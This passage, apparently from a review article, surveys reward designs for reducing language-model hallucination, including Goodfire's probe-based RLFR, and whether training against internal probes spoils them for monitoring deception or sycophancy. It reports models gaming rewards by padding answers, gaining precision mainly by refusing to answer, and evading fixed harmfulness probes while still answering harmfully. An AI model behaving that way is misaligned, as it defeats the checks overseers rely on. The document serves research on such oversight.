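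Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone shortens answers, but in their published comparison the model instead exploited the reward by including some facts that had little to do with the question. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the precision reward alone raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7% and supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0. GPT-4o therefore preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, despite these gains. Adding a small reward for detail (λ = 0.01) raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements.

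The paper's main model is therefore trained with the relevance judge (μ = 0.1) and no reward for detail. Averaged over six datasets, its precision was 68.1%, and unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8. Precision rose on all six, by between 19 and 33 points, but reached only 47% on biographies. The model's answers won 54.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimization on a fixed set of answer pairs achieved nearly the same average precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The main benefit of reinforcement learning, which took more compute, was that it reduced errors without making the answers less helpful. Fact-checking took 32 high-end GPUs, in addition to the 40 used for training, and no human readers checked the results.

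### Doing the fact-checking in advance

Li and colleagues moved the fact-checking out of the training loop. Before training, their method, *knowledge-level consistency reinforcement learning* (KLCF), samples eight answers to each question from the model and checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for that question. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model that scores the truthfulness of any claim without a search.

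During training, a language model compares each new answer with the checklist. Suppose the checklist for Dorothy Hodgkin has ten facts, and a biography states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10, and its precision on the checklist is 6/7. If the reward model gives the biography's claims an average truthfulness score of 0.8, then with the paper's preferred weights the factual part of the reward is

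$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{6}{10}+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac67+\tfrac12\cdot 0.8\approx 0.76.$$

Smaller terms cover readability, format and length.

KLCF raised the factual precision of the base Qwen2.5-14B model on FActScore biographies from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, precision rose only from 68.5% to 70.4%, but recall at 64 claims rose from 0.61 to 0.78. Both parts of the reward were necessary to improve precision and recall together. With the truthfulness score alone, precision on biographies reached 69.6%, but recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37. With the checklist alone, recall on those questions rose slightly, but precision fell.

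After a one-time preparation of about 20 hours, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. This speedup depends on the model's knowledge changing little. The checklist is drawn from eight of the model's earlier answers, so it can prompt the model to mention Hodgkin's Nobel Prize, but it can't include a fact that was missing from all eight.

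### Specifying what a good answer should include

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, take on the short, cautious answers that their earlier method produced. For each question, two language models list the points that an answer should cover, and a third merges the lists into a rubric of required and optional points. An answer's coverage C is 0.8 times the share of required points it includes. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once all the required ones are there. A biography with four of five required points therefore scores 0.64, however many optional details it adds. The full reward is

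$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,R_{\text{rel}},$$

where G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and R_rel is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's.

Rewarding G alone taught Qwen3-4B to say less. Its share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but its coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The same reward cut the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by more than half. Rewarding the rubric alone raised Qwen3-4B's coverage to 0.55 but lowered its share of fully supported answers to 10%. The combined reward raised both, to 27% of answers fully supported and coverage of 0.50.

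An all-or-nothing measure makes detailed answers look less accurate than they are. On questions about a supplied document, one judge found 85.5% of answers fully supported after training on G alone and 60.8% after training on the combined reward. But answers averaged 4.6 claims in the first case and 15.5 in the second. If errors occur independently, about 97% of claims were supported in both cases, compared with 92% before training. The combined reward may therefore have produced more than three times as many claims as G alone without making each claim less reliable.

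The rewards also affected creative writing, which the factual evaluation didn't cover. Training on G alone cut Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed opponent from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2%.

### Letting a critic choose what to check

Checking every claim wastes effort on those that are obviously true. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a second model, the *critic*, to pick out the claim most likely to be false, and an outside validator checks only that claim. If the claim is false, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer earns 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. A perfect critic would pick a false claim whenever there was one, so a single check would show whether the whole answer was correct. By contrast, if 3 of the 30 claims in a biography are false, checking one at random will find an error only 10% of the time.

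The validator has to catch the critic's false objections as well as the writer's errors. It first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic named, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. In one example, the writer produced a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. The untrained critic wrongly disputed that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, the critic challenged the statement that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, pointing out that the prayer took place in a church hall.

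With Qwen3-8B as both writer and critic, RLAC raised factual precision on eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Correct facts per biography rose from 22.5 to 24.3, and incorrect ones fell from 12.0 to 3.0. An existing method that checks every claim reached 86.7% using 438,949 checks, while RLAC used 76,800. On medical topics, RLAC raised the precision of Qwen3-4B from 90.9% to 95.5%. However, the prompts fixed the number of sentences, so the model had less room to shorten its answers than it would in ordinary use.

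The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, only about 19% of the claims it flagged were false, hardly better than picking claims at random, since roughly 18% of the writer's claims on the test biographies were false. Precision was slightly higher than with a learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but only because the writer made fewer claims, including fewer correct ones. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision fell below its starting level, so a critic can reduce the number of checks but can't make up for an unreliable validator.

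Wu and colleagues also tested RLAC on programming, where nobody can list every input on which a program might fail. The critic proposes one input, and the validator runs both the new program and a reference solution on it. If the outputs differ, the writer loses. The average score over a set of programming benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 55.1 to 56.6 for its instruction-tuned version. Training on a fixed collection of tests gave 52.3 and 55.9, so RLAC's advantage was less than one point in both cases. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for the fixed collection, and used 9% of the problems. But each test takes little compute, so the reduction matters less here than it does for checking facts.

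### Comparing the experiments

The table shows how each model changed after training. The experiments use different questions and judges, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. TruthRL is missing because its reward concerns the choice between answering and abstaining.

| What the reward pays for | Base model | Cost of the reward | Factual precision | Detail | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
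| Right answers, refusals and fully supported long answers | Qwen3-4B | Answer matching for short questions, an LLM judge for long ones | 89.9% → 97.3% of LongFact claims | 22.6 → 14.7 claims | Refused about 30% of biographies; slightly worse at competition maths |
| Supported claims and relevance | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Web searches and 32 GPUs for checking | 45.0% → 68.1% of claims | 23.5 → 29.0 supported claims | Judge preferred the untrained model on one of six datasets |
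| Checklist and truthfulness score (KLCF) | Qwen2.5-14B | 20 hours of preparation, then 127 seconds per step | 46.8% → 61.2% on biographies | LongFact recall 0.61 → 0.78 | Little change in LongFact precision |
| Support, rubric coverage and relevance | Qwen3-4B | Rubrics written in advance, then LLM judges for each answer | 21% → 27% of answers fully supported | 16.0 → 24.9 claims | Better creative writing; worse biographies without documents |
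| Surviving a critic's challenge (RLAC) | Qwen3-8B | 76,800 checks in total | 65.3% → 88.9% of facts in biographies | 22.5 → 24.3 correct facts | No separate test of relevance |

The gains in precision don't show that the models learned new facts. In the 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The improvement therefore came entirely from declining to answer. On TriviaQA, right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, but the training included other questions from the same collection.

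The biography results in *From Refuse to Richness* support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-4B had a reference document, the combined reward raised the share of fully supported biographies. Without one, the share fell from about 10% to zero, while the biographies grew slightly longer. The DeepSeek model's share without documents rose from zero to between 4% and 17%, depending on the judge, but its biographies also contained fewer claims.

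## Can signals inside the model stand in for a fact-checker?

The rewards in the previous experiments came from graders that read the model's text and either searched for evidence or learned from earlier searches. In *Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards* (RLFR), Prasad and colleagues instead compute most of the reward from measurements of a model's internal state. They rely on evidence that this state can indicate that a claim is false even when the model presents it as fact. They still need a fact-checker with web access, but only to label examples before training and to test the model afterwards.

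### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. These depend on both the token and the text before it, so "Perutz" has different activations after a passage about the Nobel Prize than after one about glaciers.

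A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as the language of a text or the truth of a claim. Nobody designs these patterns. They develop as the model learns to predict text. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects such a pattern. The simplest kind gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

$$z(h)=w^{\top}h+b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z(h)}}$$

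Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p the estimated probability that the concept is present. To build a probe for false claims, a researcher runs the model on claims with known labels and adjusts w and b until p is high for the false claims and low for the true ones. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The classifier that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted to their puzzle-solving model was a probe of this type.

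A probe can flag many false claims without detecting truth itself. If a model makes most of its mistakes about obscure people, a probe that detects obscurity will catch many of those mistakes, but it will also flag true claims about the same people.

Prasad and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why a model would hold information about its own errors and not use it. Models also write fiction, so a model may not reliably detect when a request calls for accurate facts. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the model may assess a fact in layers that have little influence on the words it produces. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

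### One false claim, step by step

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Suppose it writes the false claim from the earlier example, that Dorothy Hodgkin "shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Max Perutz". RLFR handles the claim in five steps.

1. The *localization probe* estimates whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. In this way it marks off the words about the shared prize as one claim.
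2. The *classification probe* uses the activations across those words to estimate the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the claim goes on to the next step.
3. A new prompt tells the model that a student wrote the text and that a grader has questioned this claim. The model must maintain, retract or correct it. During training it writes 32 responses.
4. A *correction probe* or a *retraction probe* estimates the probability that a response has properly repaired the error. An LLM judge, which is the original Gemma model, also checks that the response is readable and specific.
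5. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write responses like those with above-average rewards.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because the model only has to say what it doubts. The reward therefore favours corrections:

$$R_{\text{correct}}=\mathrm{clip}(p,\,0.1,\,0.95),\qquad R_{\text{retract}}=0.65\times\mathrm{clip}(p-\lambda,\,0.1,\,0.95)$$

p is the probe's estimate, and "clip" keeps the value between the two limits. The penalty λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of repairs and falls when they make up less. A correction that is too vague about the right answer can earn at most 0.65. With λ at 0.1, five responses to the claim about Hodgkin might score as follows.

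| Response | Probe's estimate | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects: Hodgkin won the prize alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| Retracts: unsure that she shared it with Perutz | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| Corrects wrongly: she shared it with John Kendrew | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Retracts vaguely: some of this may be wrong | Not used | 0 | −0.30 |
| Maintains the claim | Not used | 0 | −0.30 |

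An unreadable or overlong response receives a reward of −0.2. Under the published rules, maintaining a claim never earns a positive reward, even if the claim is true and the classification probe flagged it by mistake.

Gemma learned to retract false claims before it learned to fix them, which is harder. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed fewer than 3%. After 360 steps, it correctly retracted 36% and fixed about 17%.

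### Where the labels come from

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, labelled the examples for all four probes. It extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers to questions in LongFact++ and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers counted the claim as having insufficient information. About 65% of the claims were supported, 23% were false, and the rest had insufficient information.

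The untrained Gemma then tried to repair the false claims, and Gemini graded about 659,000 of these attempts. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, and 73% failed to address it, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. These grades became the training data for the correction and retraction probes.

During training, the probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, the policy might raise its reward by changing how it represents a bad repair without changing the words. The frozen copy always produces the same activations for the same text, so the policy can change its reward only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write false repairs that the probes score highly, as it could with any learned reward.

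### What the labels and rewards cost

Each training step needs 32,768 rewards, one for each of 32 responses to 1,024 flagged claims. At $35 per 1,000 requests, web searches with Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,064 over 300 steps. The probe rewards used 128 graphics processors for 12.43 hours, at a cost of about $3,818, or roughly a ninetieth as much. (The lower figure of $2,500 given earlier comes from a shorter account of the work by Prasad and colleagues.)

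The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling. At the same price per request, checking the claims and grading the repairs would have cost roughly $60,000, assuming one paid search per request. Including labelling would make the first training run about five times cheaper than using Gemini for every reward, rather than 90 times. Later runs could reuse the probes, so the saving would grow with each run. But if Gemini's rewards are more accurate, training with them might take fewer steps.

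### What the 58% consists of

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucination on the LongFact++ test questions, is for a system in which the probes monitor the trained model while it writes. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible repairs. The system finds the most common action among them and chooses the repair of that type with the highest probe score. It inserts this repair after the claim, often with an opening such as "actually, let me check that", and the model continues writing.

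| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without monitoring | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with repairs left in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting successful repairs and deducting damage to true claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. That improvement is still notable because training rewarded repairs and never scored the original answers. The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less.

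The 35 points come from errors the model no longer makes in the rest of its answer. If it corrects a mistake early, it may avoid later claims that build on that mistake. The corrections already in its answer may also make it less likely to make other errors. Answers with inserted repairs contain about 7% fewer claims than the original model's, which is too few to explain a 45% drop in false claims.

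The last 13 points come from the repairs themselves. Each repair leaves the false claim in the text and adds a correction or retraction after it. The two count equally, although a reader gains more from learning that Hodgkin won the prize alone than from learning only that the model is unsure.

The paper's formula, applied to its published counts, separates the effects of training, monitoring and choosing among several repairs. In the left-hand column, the system stores the repairs separately and never shows them to the model while it writes.

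| Model | Reduction with repairs stored separately | Reduction with repairs left in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt per repair | 6% | 31% |
| Trained, one attempt per repair | 31% | 57% |
| Trained, best of 32 attempts | 33% | 58% |

Training adds about 25 points whether or not repairs are left in the text, and leaving them in adds about the same amount. An untrained model with the monitor's repairs left in the text therefore does about as well as a trained model whose repairs stay outside it. Choosing the best of 32 repairs adds only one or two points for a trained model, so a developer could skip this step with little loss.

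The untrained model repaired only 21% of the false claims that the monitor caught. Surprisingly, leaving its attempted repairs in the text still reduced the number of false claims from 17.5 to 13.0. The interruption itself may make the model more cautious. Inserting similar doubts at random points would show how much of the benefit depends on the probes finding the right claims.

Prasad and colleagues also trained Gemma to imitate the example repairs, without reinforcement learning. In a single run, this reduced hallucination by 10% with repairs stored separately and 39% with repairs left in the text. The training didn't reduce the number of false claims in ordinary answers. RLFR's advantage therefore doesn't come only from showing the model the data used to build the probes.

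### Missed errors and side effects

With repairs left in the text, the monitor catches 56% of the trained model's false claims (its recall), and 85% of its flags are correct (its precision). Of every 100 false claims, the model fixes about 12, correctly retracts 20 and mishandles 24. The monitor misses the other 44.

False alarms do more damage after training. The untrained model kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, depending on the run. The trained model kept almost none, as expected, because the reward gives no credit for maintaining a claim. If the monitor wrongly flagged the claim that Hodgkin was born in Cairo, the trained model would almost certainly withdraw or change it. Such false alarms occur about once per answer, and the 58% figure already includes their effect.

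Some repairs withdraw too much. In one answer, Gemma invented details about the people in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court case about taxation, then retracted them by writing that the case didn't seem to exist. Inserted repairs can also derail an answer. In a response about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected itself successfully but later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this sort of behaviour in about 3% of answers.

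The trained model's ordinary answers don't seem to have become worse in other ways. Gemini picked them over the original model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. But the benchmark set-up seems to have underestimated both models, so it may also have missed a loss of ability. The original Gemma scored only 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, while Google reported 83.8.

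### Probes compared with written judgements

A simpler approach would be to have Gemma grade its own repairs, without probes. To test this, the researchers had the untrained model generate 256 repairs for each flagged claim, then chose one using either the probes or Gemma's written grades from 1 to 10.

With one attempted repair per claim, the model fixed or correctly retracted about 17% of the false claims that the monitor caught. Choosing among 256 attempts raised this to about 22% with written grades and 34% with the probes. The paper describes the probes' lead as nearly 15 points, although its detailed results give about 13. Results with the probes kept improving as attempts were added, while results with written grades stopped improving after a few attempts.

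Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a ranking of the repairs that the model can't produce when asked. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, and the written judge had no such training. Some of the probes' lead may therefore come from Gemini's labels rather than from access to the activations. Training Gemma on the same labels to write grades would make the comparison fairer.

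In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's written grades as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more. They didn't repeat this experiment with the final method because of the cost, so the result doesn't show how much better the probes are as a reward.

### One model and one grader

All the results come from one 12-billion-parameter model. A smaller model may not represent the truth of its claims clearly enough for a probe to detect. A larger model may represent it more clearly but make different mistakes, and a developer would have to collect new labels and fit new probes to find out.

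A more serious limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training examples and graded the final results, with mostly the same instructions and tools. As in the medical rubric experiment, some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect the grader's mistakes.

The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should reveal common mistakes but could miss rare ones. One of their randomly chosen examples shows how difficult grading can be. Gemma wrote that men reject unfair offers more often than women do in the ultimatum game, an experiment about dividing money, and its repair denied that research suggests this. Gemini marked the flat denial as a successful correction, although its own notes describe a complex set of findings. A final evaluation by human experts, or by a different model with its own sources, would give stronger evidence that hallucination fell by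 58%.

### Does training on a signal spoil it?

Many safety researchers hope to use probes to audit models, for example to detect deception that doesn't show in a model's text. They worry that using probes in training would make them useless for auditing. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a deception probe gives a high score. The model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by deceiving in a way that the probe doesn't detect. The score falls in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the model is honest.

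The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized the problem in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes both and agrees with them about straightforward uses in language models. Critics raised the same objection to Goodfire's work in the online discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*. One argued that controlling the parts of a model that researchers understand would push the unwanted behaviour into the parts they don't.

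Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on the company's wider plans, accepts that simple versions of probe training fail in this way. It argues that the details matter, and in particular that training should not "fight" the model's learning process. If a method blocks one way of learning something that the training data still rewards, the model will tend to find another. RLFR rewards the model for an alternative, writing a better repair. The frozen copy also prevents the policy from earning rewards by changing its activations alone.

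Byrnes argues that a reward based on internal states is less dangerous if it doesn't directly change the part of the system that the detector reads. Human compassion may work like this, since believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad without directly changing the belief. RLFR has a similar separation, because training doesn't change the frozen copy. But Byrnes says reinforcement learning can still strengthen a behaviour that the detector misses. In RLFR, this would be a bad repair that the frozen copy and its probes rate as good.

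### What the check on the probes shows

After training, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the correction and retraction probes still worked on the policy's own activations. They chose the best of 32 repairs twice, once using the policy's activations and once using the original model's. In both cases, the chosen repairs fixed or correctly retracted about 55% of the caught errors. Training had therefore not changed the policy's activations enough to disrupt the choice of repairs, so a developer can run the system without keeping a copy of the original model.

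The check can't rule out that the policy learned to write text that fools the probes. Both sets of activations came from the same repairs, so a misleading repair could score high on both. Gemini's grades are better evidence because Gemini judged the text with web search, and its grades also showed a rise in the share of successful repairs. So most of what the policy learned was probably real improvement, apart from any errors that Gemini and the probes share.

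The check could also easily miss damage to the probes. Choosing among 32 repairs raised the trained model's overall success rate only from 52% to 55%, compared with a rise from 17% to 31% for the untrained model, so even a badly damaged probe might have produced a result close to 55%. The smaller gain may mean that training had already removed most of the failures the probes could detect, and that the remaining ones received good scores from them.

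In a separate test, RLFR's monitor caught 62% of the untrained model's false claims and, with the same threshold of 0.7, 61% of the trained model's when repairs stayed outside the text. A probe's threshold can stop working even when the probe still ranks cases correctly. The classifier that Bottman and Oblomkov used could still tell their two kinds of puzzle apart after honesty collapsed, but in ten runs its average scores for both kinds fell on the same side of the original cutoff, so an alarm set at that level would have failed. RLFR's monitor avoided this problem, but training put less pressure on it than on the repair probes because its scores were not part of the reward.

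### Evidence from other probe training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a riskier arrangement, in which the probes read the model being trained and their scores directly determine how its weights change. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the model's activations moved to where the probes no longer detected harmfulness, but it went on giving harmful answers. This is the failure critics predict. RLFR's probes are also fixed, but they read a copy of the model that doesn't change.

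The researchers then updated the probes after every training step. This improved the model's behaviour as well as its probe scores. On a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Newly fitted probes could still distinguish honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly. The results for harmful requests were less reassuring, because the models rarely refused openly and often reinterpreted the request as something harmless or produced disrupted text. The probes could penalize harmfulness but didn't specify what a good answer would be.

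*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that new probes fitted after training reached high accuracy. The original probes held up better after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. These two studies count against the claim that training on internal signals always destroys them. They also suggest that an auditor shouldn't rely on an old probe without refitting it, which requires labelled examples of the behaviour.

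Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and auditing. Training needs probes that take little compute and can score thousands of responses per step, while an audit before release can use slower, more thorough methods. But Goodfire acknowledges in the essay that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one may weaken others. It describes all of the essay's proposed solutions as hypothetical. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, also describes the company's techniques as immature and probably unsuitable for today's most advanced models.

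## Why might success on factuality carry over to other behaviours?

Prasad and colleagues chose factual errors partly as a test case. They argue that if RLFR succeeds on such a hard open-ended task, there is "reason to believe that the technique will transfer" to others. They name two candidates for future work, neither of which they tested: *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, and the verbosity of code or reasoning.

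Success on factuality might carry over because predicting text well requires a language model to keep track of whatever shaped the text, such as whether a claim is true or a writer is sincere. If a model already has a feature for some behaviour, a small probe can learn to find it from relatively few labels. This reasoning isn't specific to facts, so a developer might only need to change the labels to train a probe for another behaviour.

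But success on a hard task is good evidence about other tasks only if they are hard for the same reason. Factuality is hard mainly because checking claims takes a lot of effort, whereas other tasks may have no trustworthy labels however much effort is spent.

### Method, behaviour and signal

"Transfer" can refer to a method, a behaviour or a signal. A *method* transfers if the same recipe works on a new behaviour with new labels and probes. For example, a team could label flattering answers, train a probe to detect flattery and use its output in the reward. A *behaviour* transfers if a trained habit appears in a task that wasn't part of the training, as when a model that has learned to retract doubtful claims about Dorothy Hodgkin also starts to report that its code failed a test. A *signal* transfers if a measure built for one behaviour also works on another, as when a probe for false statements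 also detects agreement with a user's mistake.

Goodfire's argument is that its method could work for other behaviours. This could be true even if RLFR left Gemma as sycophantic as before and the factuality probes couldn't detect sycophancy. Evidence that a signal transfers to a second behaviour supports the argument only indirectly, because it suggests that the model represents that behaviour, but not that training on the signal would improve it.

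### What the argument assumes

For the method to work on a new behaviour, five things need to be true.

1. **Labels:** the developer can buy enough trustworthy labels to fit the probes.
2. **Representation:** the model's activations contain the property that the labels describe.
3. **Calibration:** when a probe gives a probability of 70%, the property is present about 70% of the time.
4. **Improvement:** the policy finds it easier to behave better than to fool the probe.
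5. **Confirmation:** somebody can check the result without relying on the probe or on the source of its labels.

A probe can work as a reward without perfect calibration, as long as it ranks responses correctly. Calibration matters when a developer sets a threshold on the probe's score or adds the score to other rewards. It would also allow an extension that Prasad and colleagues suggest, in which a more expensive verifier takes over when the probe's score is uncertain.

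| Behaviour | Labels | Representation | Calibration | Improvement easier than fooling | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Yes, with web search | Yes | Good on one model | Yes, in the training so far | Possible, but not yet done |
| Verbosity | Yes, for reasoning that leads to a known answer | Yes, in two models | Good ranking, calibration untested | Probably, in one set of experiments | Yes, with blind judges and accuracy tests |
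| Sycophancy | Yes for facts, disputed for opinions | Yes for facts, less clear for opinions | Untested | No, in one small experiment | Yes for facts |
| Honesty about the model's own conduct | For actions, rarely for motives | For some kinds of cheating and lying | Varies with the task | Depends on the probe and the training | For recorded actions |
| Research judgement | Few, slow and possibly biased | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly by waiting for results |

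Factuality does well on the first four. The probe that classified Gemma's claims had an *AUROC* of 0.94 on claims it hadn't seen. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Prasad and colleagues also found that the probes were well calibrated and that Gemini's grades improved during training along with the probes' scores, but they accept that the policy might learn to fool the probes with longer training. Factuality is weakest on confirmation, because Gemini supplied both the labels and the final grades.

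### Verbosity is the closest test so far

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) applied a version of the recipe to reasoning models that keep writing after they have reached an answer. To create labels without human readers, they used a program that interrupted the model after each step of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Once an interruption produced the right answer, the program labelled all later steps as padding.

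They then fitted the same type of probe as RLFR to a model's activations. The probes distinguished padding from useful steps with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99 on four kinds of task. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model processed each response. If the average probe score was above a threshold, the response received no reward, even when its answer was right.

Parekh and Goyal report that training with the probe reduced padding by 11% to 100% compared with the same training without it. The 100% reduction was from only about three padded responses in 500 to none. The clearest result came from competitive programming, where the share of padded responses fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A plain length penalty made responses shorter but raised the padded share to 37.4%, so the probe did more than reward brevity.

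These results come from the same probe used in training, so the independent checks matter more. GPT-4.1, which had no access to the probe scores or the labels, rated 73% of the new programming responses as free of padding, compared with 49% for the model trained without the probe. But in side-by-side comparisons, a judge found the older model's response more padded in only 57% of programming pairs. Training with the probe may also have reduced programming accuracy. The final model solved 18.3% of the 131 programming problems, compared with 21.4% without the probe. Parekh and Goyal emphasize a higher peak during training, 37% compared with 30%. With one training run per condition, neither difference is conclusive.

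This is evidence that the method can work on a second behaviour, but the labels depended on knowing the right answer to each problem. Advice to a user or a biography of Hodgkin has no clear point where the answer is complete and the rest is padding. Parekh and Goyal leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### Do models detect the errors they agree with?

Suppose a user wrongly insists that Hodgkin was born in Oxford, and the model agrees. The model may have missed the mistake, or detected it and agreed anyway. A probe can help only in the second case, because in the first the activations contain no sign of the mistake.

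Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested this on twelve open-weight models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study examined *attention heads*, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one task, a user stated a right or wrong opinion about a trivia question. In the other, which used different questions, the model evaluated true and false statements with no user opinion. Pandey measured how much each head's output differed between the right and wrong cases, then compared the heads with the largest differences on each task.

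In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 attention heads, the two top-15 lists had 13 heads in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Some overlap is normal because models reuse components for many purposes, but the overlap was 12 to 25 times the chance level for tasks about correctness, compared with 4 to 7 times in comparisons with unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment.

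Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely moved, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, but it must have other ways to judge facts. Switching off the shared heads didn't have the same effect in the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because other components could take over. Other interventions still linked these heads to sycophancy. For example, removing the direction associated with sycophancy from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by 27 percentage points.

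The shared heads also remained after training that reduced sycophancy. Meta's later version of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with mistaken users 3.5% of the time, down from 39%. Of the top 72 heads on each task, 51 were still shared, compared with 57 before. In a controlled test, Pandey trained two smaller models against sycophancy with direct preference optimization. Their sycophancy rates fell from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%, but a probe fitted on sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before. This is encouraging for monitoring models after such training, though the training didn't reward them for changing the probe's score.

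That probe is an example of signal transfer. Probes fitted on sycophancy distinguished true from false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest. Pandey estimates that a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 and few false alarms. Nobody has tested whether Goodfire's probes for false claims would detect sycophancy in Gemma.

When a model agrees with a user's contested opinion, it uses many of the same attention heads as in sycophancy about facts and in false statements, but the heads write a different pattern into the activations. Pandey measured the cosine similarity between these patterns, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.43 and 0.81 for sycophancy about facts and false statements, but below 0.14 between opinions and either of the other two. A probe for factual mistakes would therefore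 probably miss a model that changes its view of a disputed policy to match the user's.

### Sycophancy comes in several forms

Even within sycophancy, one probe may not be enough. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each with four system prompts. Three of the prompts described personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and the fourth was neutral. The researchers isolated the effect of each persona by subtracting the activations under the neutral prompt from those under the persona prompt.

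From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the three forms perfectly from the activations. An LLM judge that saw only the text was right 57.8% of the time. It recognized approval-seeking in 72% of cases but conflict avoidance in only 18.7%, about the rate expected from guessing among its five categories. If a developer used such a judge to label training examples, the labels for conflict avoidance would be nearly useless, and a probe fitted to them might not detect that form.

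The perfect score could just reflect traces of the different system prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using only situations that encouraged one form or another. Accuracy was still 96.7%, but they acknowledge that the situations also differed in wording. More convincingly, a classifier trained in one setting reached up to 81.7% accuracy in the other, after they corrected for a constant shift. The labels "warmth" and "conflict avoidance" describe how the researchers produced the behaviour, and don't imply that Gemma has those motives.

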